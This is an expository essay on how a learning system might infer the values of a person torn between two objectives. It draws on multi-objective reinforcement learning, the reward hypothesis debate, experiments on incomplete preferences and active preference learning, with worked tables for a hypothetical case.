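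| Option | Possible outcomes | Equal weights | Maximin on the average | Maximin on each outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | (10, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay | (0, 10) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Halfway | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Researchers call the first method scalarised expected returns and the second expected scalarised returns. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) describes the first as the most common in the field. Under that method, a learner that may toss coins does not need Halfway. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) notes that randomly mixing the policies that are best under linear weights is enough to cover the non-linear rules too. For Maya, each mixture means choosing between going and staying by tossing a coin with a particular bias.

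Hayes and colleagues suggest asking whether a person benefits from the average of many outcomes or from a single outcome. A daily commuter may care about the average over a month, so a fast, expensive trip can make up for a slow, cheap one. A patient cares about the result of her own treatment, and would probably object if a doctor chose her medicine at random. Maya is more like the patient, because she will live with (10, 0) or (0, 10), and never with their average, (5, 5). The case for Halfway depends on judging single outcomes rather than averages, which seems right for a decision she makes once. The case would be much weaker for a choice she repeats, such as whether to spend a given weekend on work or with her father.

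### A softer rule

Strict maximin is crude because it ranks options only by their worse-served objective. If the employer raised its offer to (11, 3), maximin would still choose Halfway, even though Maya would lose 7 points of career to gain 1 of family.

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, looked for something between maximin and a plain sum. They give conflicting values within a single human as one of their motives, alongside conflicts between people. The most successful of their rules transforms each score $x$ before adding:

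$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x+1) & \text{if } x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A gain of 3 adds about 1.4 to the total, while a loss of 3 subtracts about 19. Large gains on one objective bring diminishing returns, and losses quickly become unacceptable. On Maya's scores, going and staying each total 2.40, Go-plus totals 3.18 and Halfway totals 3.22, so Halfway wins narrowly. The offer of (11, 3) would beat it with 3.87.

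The result depends heavily on where zero is set. Smith and colleagues want an action to count as positive only if it is better than doing nothing. If doing nothing means Maya stays near her father, staying is the zero point, going becomes (10, −10) and Halfway becomes (4, −6). The rule now chooses staying by a wide margin, and so does strict maximin. A weighted sum ranks the options the same way wherever zero is set, because moving the zero point changes every option's total by the same amount. Someone who uses a non-linear rule to protect both of Maya's objectives must first decide what counts as a loss to her.

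The researchers tested their rules in four small grid worlds, where an agent had to finish a task without causing damage. In one, it delivered bottles that could break if it dropped them. In another, it had to push a box out of its way without getting it stuck in a corner. They compared the soft rule with a plain sum and with an earlier threshold rule, which first brings safety up to a set level and then maximizes performance on the task. These are the average scores during training, over 100 repetitions:

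| Environment | Soft rule | Threshold rule | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 6.54 | 1.81 | 1.48 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.99 | 27.09 | 28.76 |
| Doors | 4.38 | 3.87 | −0.47 |
| Box pushing | −10.29 | 10.76 | −14.97 |

No rule was best on every task. The soft rule did well with breakable bottles and badly with the box, and after training it differed very little from the threshold rule. In a second experiment, the researchers applied the rule to each reward as it arrived instead of to the agent's estimates of long-run value, and the advantage with breakable bottles disappeared.

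The experiments provide little evidence about a torn person, because they assumed a right trade-off and measured how quickly each agent approached it. The two objectives were a task and a safety constraint, and the final score was a weighted sum in which one unit of safety counted for 10 to 50 units of the task. Smith and colleagues also leave open whether a learner needs separate objectives, or whether uncertainty about what people prefer, as in the one-reward design, would be enough.

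### Is a single number enough?

Researchers also disagree more broadly about whether a single reward can represent any goal. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that intelligence can arise from maximizing a reward. They noted that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and treated methods with several objectives as solutions for special cases.

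Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is the special case, since it is a vector with one entry. They accept that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but argue that a weighted combination cannot reach every good solution. Some goals also have strict priorities, as when a person puts family first and considers career only when options are equally good for the family. They add that a system that learns about each objective separately can adapt almost immediately when priorities change, whereas one trained only on a combined reward has no basis for doing so.

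Defenders of the single number can reply to the first point that the designers could apply maximin to each outcome and use the result as the reward. Halfway would then get 4 points, and going and staying would each get 0. An ordinary learner with this reward would choose Halfway and refuse the coin toss. The one-reward learner could even have had this reward among its candidates from the start. So one number can produce the compromise for a decision that Maya makes once and judges by its outcome, as long as the number isn't a weighted sum.

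In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) describe a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles over histories. They prove that maximizing a sum of single-number rewards, each depending only on the latest step, can express those preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. One of these, transitivity, requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Maya's case raises doubts about the other four.

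Completeness requires that every pair of options be ranked, even if they are ranked as equally good. If going and staying are incomparable for Maya, her preferences are incomplete. A single reward function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and either one number is larger or the two are equal. A vector of rewards can leave the pair unranked, but only until the learner scalarizes it. Maximin also ranks every pair, and it ranks going and staying equally.

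Independence requires that a preference between two options survive when both are mixed with the same third one. Suppose Maya wants the best career she can have while keeping her family's expected score at 4 or more. She then prefers Halfway to going, which leaves her family with 0. Now suppose she tosses a coin, will stay if it lands tails, and must choose between Halfway and going for heads. Her expected vector is (2, 7) if she chooses Halfway and (5, 5) if she chooses going. Both satisfy her limit and the second is better for her career, so her preference reverses. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with constraints can violate independence.

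Continuity requires that if Maya ranks staying above Halfway and Halfway above going, some gamble between staying and going must be exactly as good to her as Halfway. If she gives family strict priority, no such gamble exists. A 40 percent chance of staying and a 60 percent chance of going ties with Halfway on family, at 4, and beats it on career, 6 to 4, so she prefers the gamble. With any smaller chance of staying, the gamble is worse for her family and she rejects it.

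The last condition is, roughly, that an earlier step may change how much a preference between two futures matters but may not reverse it. Suppose Maya can sign one-year contracts and cares about her worse-served objective over two years. A year abroad followed by a year at home gives (10, 10), or 10 points by maximin, while two years of Halfway give only 8. After a year in either place she wants to spend the next in the other, so the first year can reverse her preference about the second. If the learner scored each year separately, the alternating plan would get 0 and Halfway would get 8. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, therefore say that a system should apply a non-linear rule to accumulated totals, not to each step's reward. Bowling and colleagues point to a remedy for such cases, which is to let the reward depend on a record of what has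 happened so far.

A learner that maximizes a single number can compromise between objectives and, with enough memory, take turns between them. But a single number cannot represent a person who has no ranking of two options. On the several-objectives reading, Maya is such a person.

### Where today's objectives come from

Researchers now build systems with vector rewards for robots and chatbots, but the objectives mostly come from several people or from labeled criteria. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated robots on comparisons from several teachers and fits a separate reward model to each teacher. It then trains a population of policies that weight the teachers differently, and each person chooses the policy that suits them instead of accepting a single compromise. Each teacher has one fixed set of weights, so the conflict is only between teachers.

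*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) similarly models experts who care about the same features but give them different private weights. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) train a language model on several criteria, such as mathematical accuracy, helpfulness and how engaging a tutor is. Each criterion has its own comparisons and its own output layer, and the user sets the weights when the model runs.

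To use such a system, Maya would have to answer separately for her career side and her family side, as if they were two teachers, or already know that career and family are the right labels. A learner that has only her mixed answers would first have to recover the two columns from those answers.

The 2024 overview by Vamplew and colleagues describes an agent that adapts to a single user. It learns a set of Pareto-optimal policies, runs one and watches how the person reacts. If the person seems displeased, it apologizes, revises its model of their preferences and switches to another policy. This works when the agent has misjudged what the person prefers. But Maya would have reason to be displeased with any option, so the agent might keep apologizing and switching.

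### Does the vector only postpone the choice?

Multi-objective reinforcement learning finds the efficient trade-offs but, as Ecoffet and Lehman point out, doesn't determine which one to use. This objection applies to all of the systems above. Maya's three original options are all Pareto-optimal, so a learner that returns the full set leaves her with the same choice she started with.

Postponing the choice can still be worthwhile because it lets Maya decide, rather than an engineer who has never met her, and keeps Halfway available until she does. If a few years abroad shift her weight on career from 0.5 to 0.7, the learner can use the new weight without relearning what each option does for her family. These benefits depend on someone eventually choosing. If Maya hasn't decided by the employer's deadline, the learner has to use a rule of its own, whether or not that rule uses weights.

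Ecoffet and Lehman looked for a rule that would be fair to moral theories with no common scale. In their first proposal, Nash voting, each theory gets an equal budget of votes to use for or against actions, and the system multiplies those votes by its degree of belief in the theory. They found that this can exclude compromises, because an action that no theory ranks first cannot win. For example, Halfway would lose if Maya's career and family were the voters.

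Their second proposal, variance voting, rescales the theories' scores so that they all have the same spread, then adds them. Maya's two columns contain the same three numbers in a different order, so they already have the same spread. The method therefore just adds them with equal weights, and Halfway comes last again.

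## Can a learner tell from answers which case it faces?

So far, the designers have decided in advance whether Maya has one true reward or several objectives. They could instead give the learner hypotheses of both kinds and have it use her answers to choose between them.

### Adding a third hypothesis

The learner that asked Maya "Go or Stay?" ten times had only two hypotheses, "career" and "family", each with a 5 percent error rate. It usually became confident in one of them by chance. Suppose the designers add a third hypothesis, "holds both", in which she has both attitudes and gives either answer half the time. Any particular sequence of ten answers has a probability of 1 in 1,024 under that hypothesis. A sequence with five of each answer requires five errors under either "career" or "family", so its probability is $0.95^5 \times 0.05^5$, or about 1 in 4 million. A 5–5 split therefore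 favors "holds both" over either of the others by about 4,000 to 1.

| Split of the ten answers | Odds of "holds both" against the leading side | Learner's probability for "holds both" |
|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 4,039 to 1 | 99.95% |
| 6–4 | 213 to 1 | 99.5% |
| 7–3 | 11 to 1 | 92% |
| 8–2 | 1 to 1.7 | 37% |
| 9–1 | 1 to 32 | 3% |
| 10–0 | 1 to 613 | 0.2% |

The last column assumes the learner started with a probability of one third for each hypothesis. If Maya is equally likely to give either answer each time, her answers split 7–3 or closer 89 percent of the time. Someone with one of the two rewards and a 5 percent error rate would produce such a split about 1 percent of the time. In the model, the third hypothesis therefore prevents most cases of collapse and rarely leads the learner to misjudge someone who has one of the two rewards.

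However, "holds both" predicts only a 50 percent chance of each answer, which is also what we would expect if Maya found the two options equally good or tapped a button without reading. The test also depends on the assumed error rate. If people who care only about their career can err 40 percent of the time, a 7–3 split is 1.8 times as likely under "career" as under "holds both", and a 5–5 split is almost as likely under "career" as under "holds both".

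The order of the answers helps distinguish "holds both" from one rival explanation, that Maya changed her mind. Suppose a person switches sides once, at any of the nine points between answers and in either direction, and answers against their current side 5 percent of the time. Five "go" answers followed by five "stay" answers are about 38 times more likely under that hypothesis than under "holds both". If the two answers alternate, the sequence is about 700 times more likely under "holds both". A learner that only counts answers would treat the two sequences alike.

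### Noise that grows with the conflict

To separate conflict from carelessness or a tie, the learner has to ask about more than one pair of options. The reason lies in Lemma 4 of Benavoli and colleagues, which gives the size of the apparent errors that a consistent person with two utilities makes in forced choices. She draws a fresh weight $w$ for each choice and picks the option with the higher weighted sum, without ever misreading a question or miscalculating. Her weights have a mean $t$ and a strength $s$, and the greater the strength, the less they vary. When $s$ is large, the probability that she picks $x$ over $y$ is

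$$P(x \succ y) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{t\,\Delta_c + (1-t)\,\Delta_f}{\tau\,|\Delta_c - \Delta_f|}\right), \qquad \tau = \sqrt{\frac{t(1-t)}{s}}$$

Here $\Delta_c$ is $x$'s career score minus $y$'s, and $\Delta_f$ is the same difference for family. The numerator is $x$'s average advantage and the denominator is the noise. $\Phi$ turns their ratio into a probability. A ratio of 0 gives 50 percent and a ratio of 1 gives 84 percent.

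Suppose Maya's weight on career has a mean of 0.5 and a strength of 25. Then $\tau$ is 0.1, and about two-thirds of her weights fall between 0.4 and 0.6.

| Comparison | Career difference | Family difference | Average advantage | Noise | First option wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go-plus or Go | +1 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Go or Halfway | +6 | −4 | 1 | 1 | 84% |
| Go-plus or Stay | +11 | −9 | 1 | 2 | 69% |
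| Go or Stay | +10 | −10 | 0 | 2 | 50% |

In three of these comparisons, the first option is better by an average of 1 point, yet she chooses it 100, 84 and 69 percent of the time. Go-plus is better than Go at every weight, so changing the weight cannot affect that choice. She chooses Go-plus over Stay only when the weight on career is above 0.45. Her answers look less reliable as the conflict between the two scores grows.

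An ordinary learner assumes the same amount of noise in every comparison. If Go and Stay split evenly, it infers that they have the same utility, so it must predict that Go-plus beats both equally often. Maya's answers don't fit that prediction, whatever utilities the learner tries. This is the small-improvement test expressed in frequencies, and the learner can run it without knowing any of her scores. Suppose it asks about each pair 20 times, and Go-plus beats Go all 20 times but beats Stay only 14 times. These answers are about 109 times as likely under two separate win rates as under one shared rate of 85 percent, though the learner should discount that figure somewhat because the two-rate account has an extra parameter.

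The learner can use Halfway as a second check. In pairs, Maya picks Halfway 16 percent of the time, whether the other option is Go or Stay. If the learner offers all three options, she never picks it, because no single weight makes it best. The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to three options predicts she would pick it about 9 percent of the time.

These patterns are evidence of conflict, but they could have other explanations. Go-plus and Go have nearly the same description, so even someone with a single ranking would find them easy to compare, and she might be much less accurate when comparing two different lives. The learner could check by offering a very different job that is also better for both career and family. If Maya hesitates there too, she has difficulty comparing unlike things. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) show that inferring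 incomplete preferences from a small improvement also requires certain rationality conditions, and they identify the exact conditions for a strong and a weak version of the argument.

A more basic difficulty is that Lemma 4 fits both readings of Maya's hesitation. The lemma describes a person who intends to use the weight $t$ but applies it unsteadily. On the one-reward reading, $t$ could be Maya's true trade-off and each draw a slightly wrong guess at it, while on the several-objectives reading, no draw is more correct than another. The formula is the same in both cases, so no number of forced choices between pairs can tell them apart. Maya could also hold both objectives without her answers showing it. At a strength of 2,500, her weight would barely move, and she would choose Go-plus over Stay practically every time.

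### When a person can say "I can't compare these"

Benavoli and colleagues argue that developers should stop forcing people to choose between options, and they object in particular to the forced comparisons that chatbot developers commonly use. As an illustration, they simulate someone with two utilities who may keep both options when each is better in one respect. After 100 such choices, the learner recovers the shape of both utilities but not their exact scales, because stretching either scale would leave the choices unchanged. However, the researchers told the learner in advance that there were two utilities.

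In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) work out in more detail what a learner can recover from such answers. A person sees two options, such as two routes a robot might take, and gives one of four replies: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Drago and colleagues treat the last reply as evidence of where the person's objectives conflict, whereas existing systems, they note, commonly discard it as an error.

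Their model gives each reply a score. With two objectives, and the same differences $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_f$ as before, the scores are

| Reply | Score |
|---|---|
| First is better | $(\Delta_c+\Delta_f)/2$ |
| Second is better | $-(\Delta_c+\Delta_f)/2$ |
| Equally good | $\alpha$ |
| Incomparable | $\gamma\,\lvert\Delta_c-\Delta_f\rvert/\sqrt{2}+\beta$ |

The probability of a reply is $e$ raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all four replies. The parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how readily the person calls options equal or incomparable, and $\gamma$ describes how sensitive she is to conflict. The gap between $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_f$, which set the amount of noise in Lemma 4, here raises the score of one of the four replies.

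Take $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. The model then makes these predictions for Maya:

| Comparison | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable | Most likely reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go or Stay | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 7.1 | Incomparable (99.7%) |
| Go-plus or Stay | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 7.1 | Incomparable (99.6%) |
| Go-plus or Go | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | First better (47%) |
| Two equally good plane seats | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Equal (35%) |

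Unlike forced choices, these replies distinguish the job from the seat, and sweetening the offer barely changes the reply about going and staying.

With a single objective, the score for "incomparable" is $\beta$ for every pair, so the model predicts that Maya is no more likely to give that reply about her job than about her seat, apart from the effect of the other scores. A learner can therefore fit the model with one objective and with two, and check which version better predicts held-out answers. The version with two will predict better if Maya tends to answer "incomparable" when career and family favor different options.

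The richer answers make the fitting harder. To fit a Bradley–Terry model, a computer can start with rough utilities and keep improving them, because the error surface is *convex*, meaning it is shaped like a bowl and every downhill path leads to the bottom. Drago and colleagues prove that no model meeting their basic requirements for the four replies has this property when there are two or more objectives. "Incomparable" shows that each option is better on some objective, but not which option is better on which objective. A difference of +10 on career and −10 on family explains the reply very well, and so does the reverse. Halfway between them is a difference of 0 on both, which gives the reply a probability of only 22 percent. The error surface therefore has two valleys with a ridge between them, and the learner can end up in a poor one. For two objectives, they give a procedure that finds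 the best fit efficiently as long as the number of features describing the options stays fixed. They leave the problem open for three.

### What the answers leave open

Even a perfect fit does not fully reveal the objectives. Drago and colleagues prove that a learner can recover the total of the objectives for each option if it knows how many objectives there are, describes the options by known features that add up linearly, and sees a sufficiently varied set of comparisons. With two objectives, it can also recover each one separately, but not which is which or how large the conflict between them is.

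The missing labels are a minor problem, since someone can look at the columns and recognize which is career. The unknown size of the conflict matters more. If the learner sets $\gamma$ ten times too high, it can compensate by shrinking the gap between each option's two scores to a tenth of its size, so that going becomes (5.5, 4.5), staying becomes (4.5, 5.5) and Halfway remains (4, 4). It still predicts every reply with exactly the same probability. But Halfway originally gave Maya's worse-served objective a higher score than going or staying did, and on the new scores it is worse than both of them on both objectives.

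It would help to also require that a clear preference be more likely than "incomparable" when one option is better on every objective. With two objectives, the model satisfies this requirement when $\gamma$ is below about 0.71, which rules out the tenfold shrinkage in the example. With more than three objectives, no value of $\gamma$ satisfies both this requirement and the basic ones.

With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of columns produce the same replies. The replies show how far an option's advantages spread around their average, but only partly how that spread divides among the objectives. A learner can therefore rotate the pattern around the average without changing any prediction. If Maya also cared about her friendships, the learner might recover three columns that each mix career, family and friends, and she might not recognize any of them. Drago and colleagues conjecture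 that four replies can pin down only a limited number of objectives, however many answers the learner collects.

The answer "incomparable" is ambiguous. Drago and colleagues cite a 1995 analysis by Tsoukiàs and Vincke that gives two kinds of reason for it. The person may lack information, face an unclear question or be somewhat irrational. Alternatively, she may see a real conflict between the options. Drago and colleagues assume conflict in their model. If Maya says "incomparable" because the employer hasn't told her how long the contract lasts, the model could treat this missing information as a second objective.

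Missing facts are the easier case, because the learner can supply them and ask her again. If she chooses readily once she has read the contract, she wasn't torn. But she might lack information about herself, as the one-reward reading supposes, and no document would supply that. Drago and colleagues also summarize experiments in which people could put off a choice. In a 1992 experiment, people did so more often as the conflict between options increased, and in one from 1997, they also did so when the options were similarly attractive. Declining to choose is therefore weak evidence of conflict unless the learner knows something about the options.

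### Experiments that let people decline to rank

Economists have tested whether people use such an answer when it is available. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked 639 people in their main sample to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For example, one gamble paid $11 if it was a verb and $9 if it wasn't, and another paid $2 if it was and $14 if it wasn't. People could rank either gamble higher, rank them the same, or say "I don't know how I rank" them. To discourage careless answers, the researchers fitted an algorithm to each person's answers, leaving out the "don't know" ones, and based some bonuses on what it predicted that person would choose in a new question.

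Of these people, 39 percent said "don't know" at least once, and it made up about 3 percent of all answers. It was the slowest reply to give. People tended to use it for gambles that were relatively far apart, which suggests it didn't just mean that two gambles were too close to distinguish. In a version with more complex and ambiguous gambles, 76 percent of people used it.

The experiment also separated doubt about how likely a verb was from doubt about how much risk to take. Among people who were certain of their probability estimate, 36 percent still said "don't know" at least once, compared with 43 percent of the others. When Nielsen and Rigotti told people the exact probability, about the same share gave that answer. They conclude that the main cause is imprecise tastes rather than imprecise beliefs. A value learner therefore could not have removed most of the hesitation by supplying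 facts.

Imprecise tastes could be unknown tastes or conflicting ones. In the formal theory behind the experiment, someone with imprecise tastes has several utility functions and prefers one gamble to another only if all of them rank it higher, much like a person with a vector reward. But when the researchers asked people why they had used the answer, 75 percent said they didn't know which gamble they preferred, and only 17 percent said they didn't know how to compare the gambles. The more common explanation seems to describe a preference that the person can't identify, though people may just have been repeating the wording of the button.

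The same people also made the comparisons without the "don't know" and "the same" options. Their forced choices contained far more cycles, where someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Indifference and "don't know" answers could account for about a third of these. In addition, 95 percent of people reversed at least one clear preference between the two versions, and Nielsen and Rigotti interpret this as incompleteness that people did not report. But carelessness could produce a similar figure. With about 50 comparisons and a 5 percent chance of a careless reversal on each, 92 percent of people would reverse at least once. Their stronger evidence is that reversals were most common on the comparisons where other people most often said "don't know", a pattern that carelessness alone would not produce.

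People can also hesitate because they want to leave the decision to chance. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) studied choices involving bets with known and unknown odds. In their first experiment, about half of the participants chose in a way that standard models of complete preferences could not explain. Among people with this pattern in a second experiment, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third behaved as if they liked randomizing between the bets, and the rest fitted both accounts. Further experiments ruled out choice mistakes, regret aversion and several other explanations.

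A run of mixed answers might therefore come from a Maya who can rank every option and ranks a coin toss highest. The two states may also occur together. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2023) describes a test for choices that very general kinds of complete preferences could not produce. People who made such choices were also more likely to randomize deliberately. So asking Maya whether she would like to toss a coin might not show the learner which state she is in.

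All of these experiments used small bets, and *Difficult Decisions* and Cettolin and Riedl both looked for incompleteness in choices under uncertainty. The experiments show that some people cannot or will not rank some options, but not that their values conflict as Maya's do. The researchers also picked the questions, and a learner that has to work with whatever choices a person happens to make is worse off. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Ribeiro 2025) reports a result by Ribeiro and Cajueiro that it is computationally hard to check whether such choices fit an incomplete preference.

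### Asking again on another day

Moral dilemmas are closer to Maya's situation, and two research projects have asked people the same moral questions repeatedly. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), people chose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. They answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered to make the questions harder to recognize.

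The larger experiment described patients by the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependents, their time on the waiting list, their weight and how many hours they could work afterwards. The researchers analyzed the 52 people who had answered at least half of the questions. On three easy questions, people gave their usual answer at least 99 percent of the time. On three controversial ones, they departed from it 12 to 14 percent of the time on average. People varied widely, since some never changed an answer to a controversial question and others split evenly. Only five of the 52 were consistent on all six questions.

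Careless tapping explains little of this inconsistency. After each choice, people saw a window where they could confirm it or go back, and they went back less than 2 percent of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice. On one question, those answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual ones. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain it either. In one of the easy questions, the patients differed on all five features, as they did in the controversial questions, but four of the five features favored the same patient.

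Boerstler and colleagues then used a Bradley–Terry model to estimate the priority that each person gave each patient. People answered the controversial questions less consistently when the two patients' estimated priorities were close (the correlation between consistency and the size of the gap was 0.43). But because the model gives each patient a single number, it cannot show whether a close call is a conflict between objectives or a near tie.

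*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, deliberately varied the amount of conflict. It analyzed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions, choosing between patients who differed on up to eight features. Six questions were repeated. In two of them, seven features favored one patient and one favored the other. In another two, the features split two against two, with the other four equal, and in the last two they split four against four. On average, people changed their answers 6 to 20 percent of the time, and they were less consistent on the evenly split questions.

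An even split makes a question both closer and more conflicted, so this result alone doesn't separate the effect of closeness from the effect of conflict. But Keswani and colleagues also found that people who relied on more features were less consistent, even after accounting for how close each question was for them. Shifting weights would produce that pattern, because someone who uses only one feature has nothing to reweigh, but so would the greater effort of keeping eight features in mind.

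They then fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and split people at the median by how consistent their answers were and by how stable their fitted models were.

| | Stable model | Shifting model |
|---|---|---|
| More consistent answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Less consistent answers | 55 people | 153 people |

The 55 people whose answers varied around a fairly stable model are closest to the person in Lemma 4, who has a steady mean weight and a fresh draw each time. The 153 in the last cell are harder to interpret because the importance they gave each feature changed from session to session, which could mean that they were changing their minds or answering partly at random. They also answered faster than the 55, which suggests that they deliberated less. A neural network trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for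 the 153 than for the 147 people in the first cell.

Watching how someone's answers change over time may not be enough to separate the one-reward reading from the several-objectives reading. Someone who is estimating her own true ranking should become steadier as she thinks about it, while someone with two lasting objectives need not. People with consistent answers did move toward simpler models over the sessions, relying more on the features that mattered most to them. But Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have been forming their preferences as they made more choices, or may have grown tired and looked for a shortcut. They conclude that choices alone cannot show why someone's preferences changed, and that researchers also need to collect people's reasons. If Maya answers "go" every time by the tenth week, she may have discovered what she wanted all along, made up her mind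 along the way, or become tired of the question.

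## Which questions does each learner ask?

A learner can ask Maya questions other than "Go or Stay?" In *active learning*, it uses her earlier answers to choose each new question, picking the one it expects to learn the most from. Its choice depends on whether it assumes that she has one true reward.

### Measuring a question in bits

The usual measure of a question is its information gain, which builds on *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable something is. If the possible answers have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the entropy is

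$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an answer that is certain has an entropy of 0. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, write information gain as the difference between two entropies:

$$\text{information gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \sum_i P(R_i)\,H(\text{answer} \mid R_i)$$

The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is to the learner now. The second measures how unpredictable it would still be, on average, if the learner knew the true reward. This remaining unpredictability comes from the person, who may make mistakes or find the options equally good. A question scores well when the learner can't predict the answer but the person can give it with confidence.

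Suppose again that the learner considers "career" and "family" equally likely to be Maya's true reward and assumes a 5 percent error rate whenever one option is better.

| Question | Entropy of the answer | Expected entropy once the reward is known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go or Stay? | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |
| Go-plus or Go? | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits | 0 |
| Which of two equally good plane seats? | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

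The learner cannot predict whether she will say "go" or "stay", but given her reward, it could predict her answer except when she makes an occasional error. Asking "Go-plus or Go?" provides no information because both candidate rewards favor Go-plus. The seat question provides none either, because she would be equally likely to give either answer under both candidates.

Without the second term, the learner would rate a question about the seat as highly as one about the job. Bıyık and colleagues found this flaw in a popular earlier method, volume removal, which scores questions only by how evenly the learner's predictions are split. They proved that a question with identical options gets the highest possible score under that method. In their example, a robot learning how fast to move asks whether someone prefers 4.9 or 5.1 meters per second. The answer would cut the range of speeds in half,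 but nobody can see the difference between the two. Robots learned faster with information gain in their simulations, and users found its questions easier to answer.

### Why a one-reward learner returns to the dilemma

*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) describes information gain as a search for the question on which the learner's candidates disagree most. Maya's candidates disagree when career and family favor different options, so the learner asks about the choices where she is torn. The learner also treats "Go or Stay?" as an easy question because Maya would answer it correctly 95 percent of the time under either candidate, although she finds it the hardest on the list.

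If she had one of these rewards, the question would soon lose its value. After one "go", a second answer is worth only 0.17 bits, and after two, a third is worth 0.01. But a "stay" that cancels an earlier "go" returns the learner to even odds, and the question is worth 0.71 bits again. The table compares this learner with two others from earlier sections, which both start with their hypotheses equally likely.

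| What the learner considers possible | Value of the first "Go or Stay?" | Value after five answers of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| Career or family | 0.71 bits | 0.71 bits |
| Any fixed blend of the two | 0.32 bits | 0.07 bits |
| Career, family or "holds both" | 0.48 bits | under 0.001 bits |

After ten answers, the career-or-family learner rates another question as highly as it did at the start. The blending learner gives another question almost no value because it now estimates that the two options are worth about the same to her. The learner that allows for "holds both" assigns a probability close to 1 to the next answer being random again, with either option equally likely, whatever it has learned so far.

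### When to stop asking

Answering questions takes time and patience, so Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain. They prove that a learner using this measure should stop exactly when no available question's information gain outweighs its penalty. A follow-up, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), tested the rule on simulated users in four robot and driving environments. The total information gained, minus the penalties, came close to the best achievable.

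The rule works badly for a torn person if the learner assumes one reward. Suppose the learner stops when it expects the next question to yield less than 0.1 bits of information. The career-or-family learner then asks until one answer leads the other by two. If the person has one of those rewards, this takes an average of 2.2 answers, and the learner is right 99.7 percent of the time. Maya's answers are coin tosses, so it takes an average of four, and the learner ends up 99.7 percent sure of a randomly chosen side. With a fixed plan of ten questions, the learner stayed undecided in the quarter of cases that ended in a tie. With this stopping rule, it never stops at a tie, so in the model it always collapses onto one side.

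The learner that allows for "holds both" has a better reason to stop. After two answers of each kind, it assigns a 93 percent probability to Maya holding both attitudes, and a fifth answer would provide only 0.05 bits of information. Her next answer is as unpredictable as before, but nearly all of that unpredictability is now in the second term of the formula. More answers can reduce the learner's uncertainty about Maya but can't remove a conflict that is really hers, so the learner should stop asking which side wins once that conflict accounts for nearly all the remaining unpredictability.

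The same distinction applies to her weights. If her weight on career varies around a steady mean, as in Lemma 4 of Benavoli and colleagues, more answers will improve the learner's estimates of the mean and of how widely the weight varies, but they won't make the weight vary less. Once both estimates are precise enough for the learner's purposes, further questions of this kind waste her time.

The way costs are assigned to questions also affects which ones the learner asks. In the follow-up's test, a question had a lower cost when its options differed much more on one feature than on any other, because such questions are easier to interpret. The options in "Go or Stay?" differ by 10 points on both of Maya's objectives, so that question would have one of the highest costs. A designer who only wanted to keep questions simple could therefore accidentally steer a one-reward learner away from the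 dilemma.

### One objective at a time

A learner that keeps several objectives can ask about each separately. Maya can easily answer "Which would be better for your career, going or staying?" even though she is torn between the two options overall. If the learner doesn't yet know the answer and she errs 5 percent of the time, it gains 0.71 bits without asking her to weigh her career against her other objectives.

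*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models. Each question combines a pair of chatbot answers with one objective, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. The method favors a question if the model being trained seems to rank the two answers differently from that objective, and if earlier questions about the same objective weren't similar.

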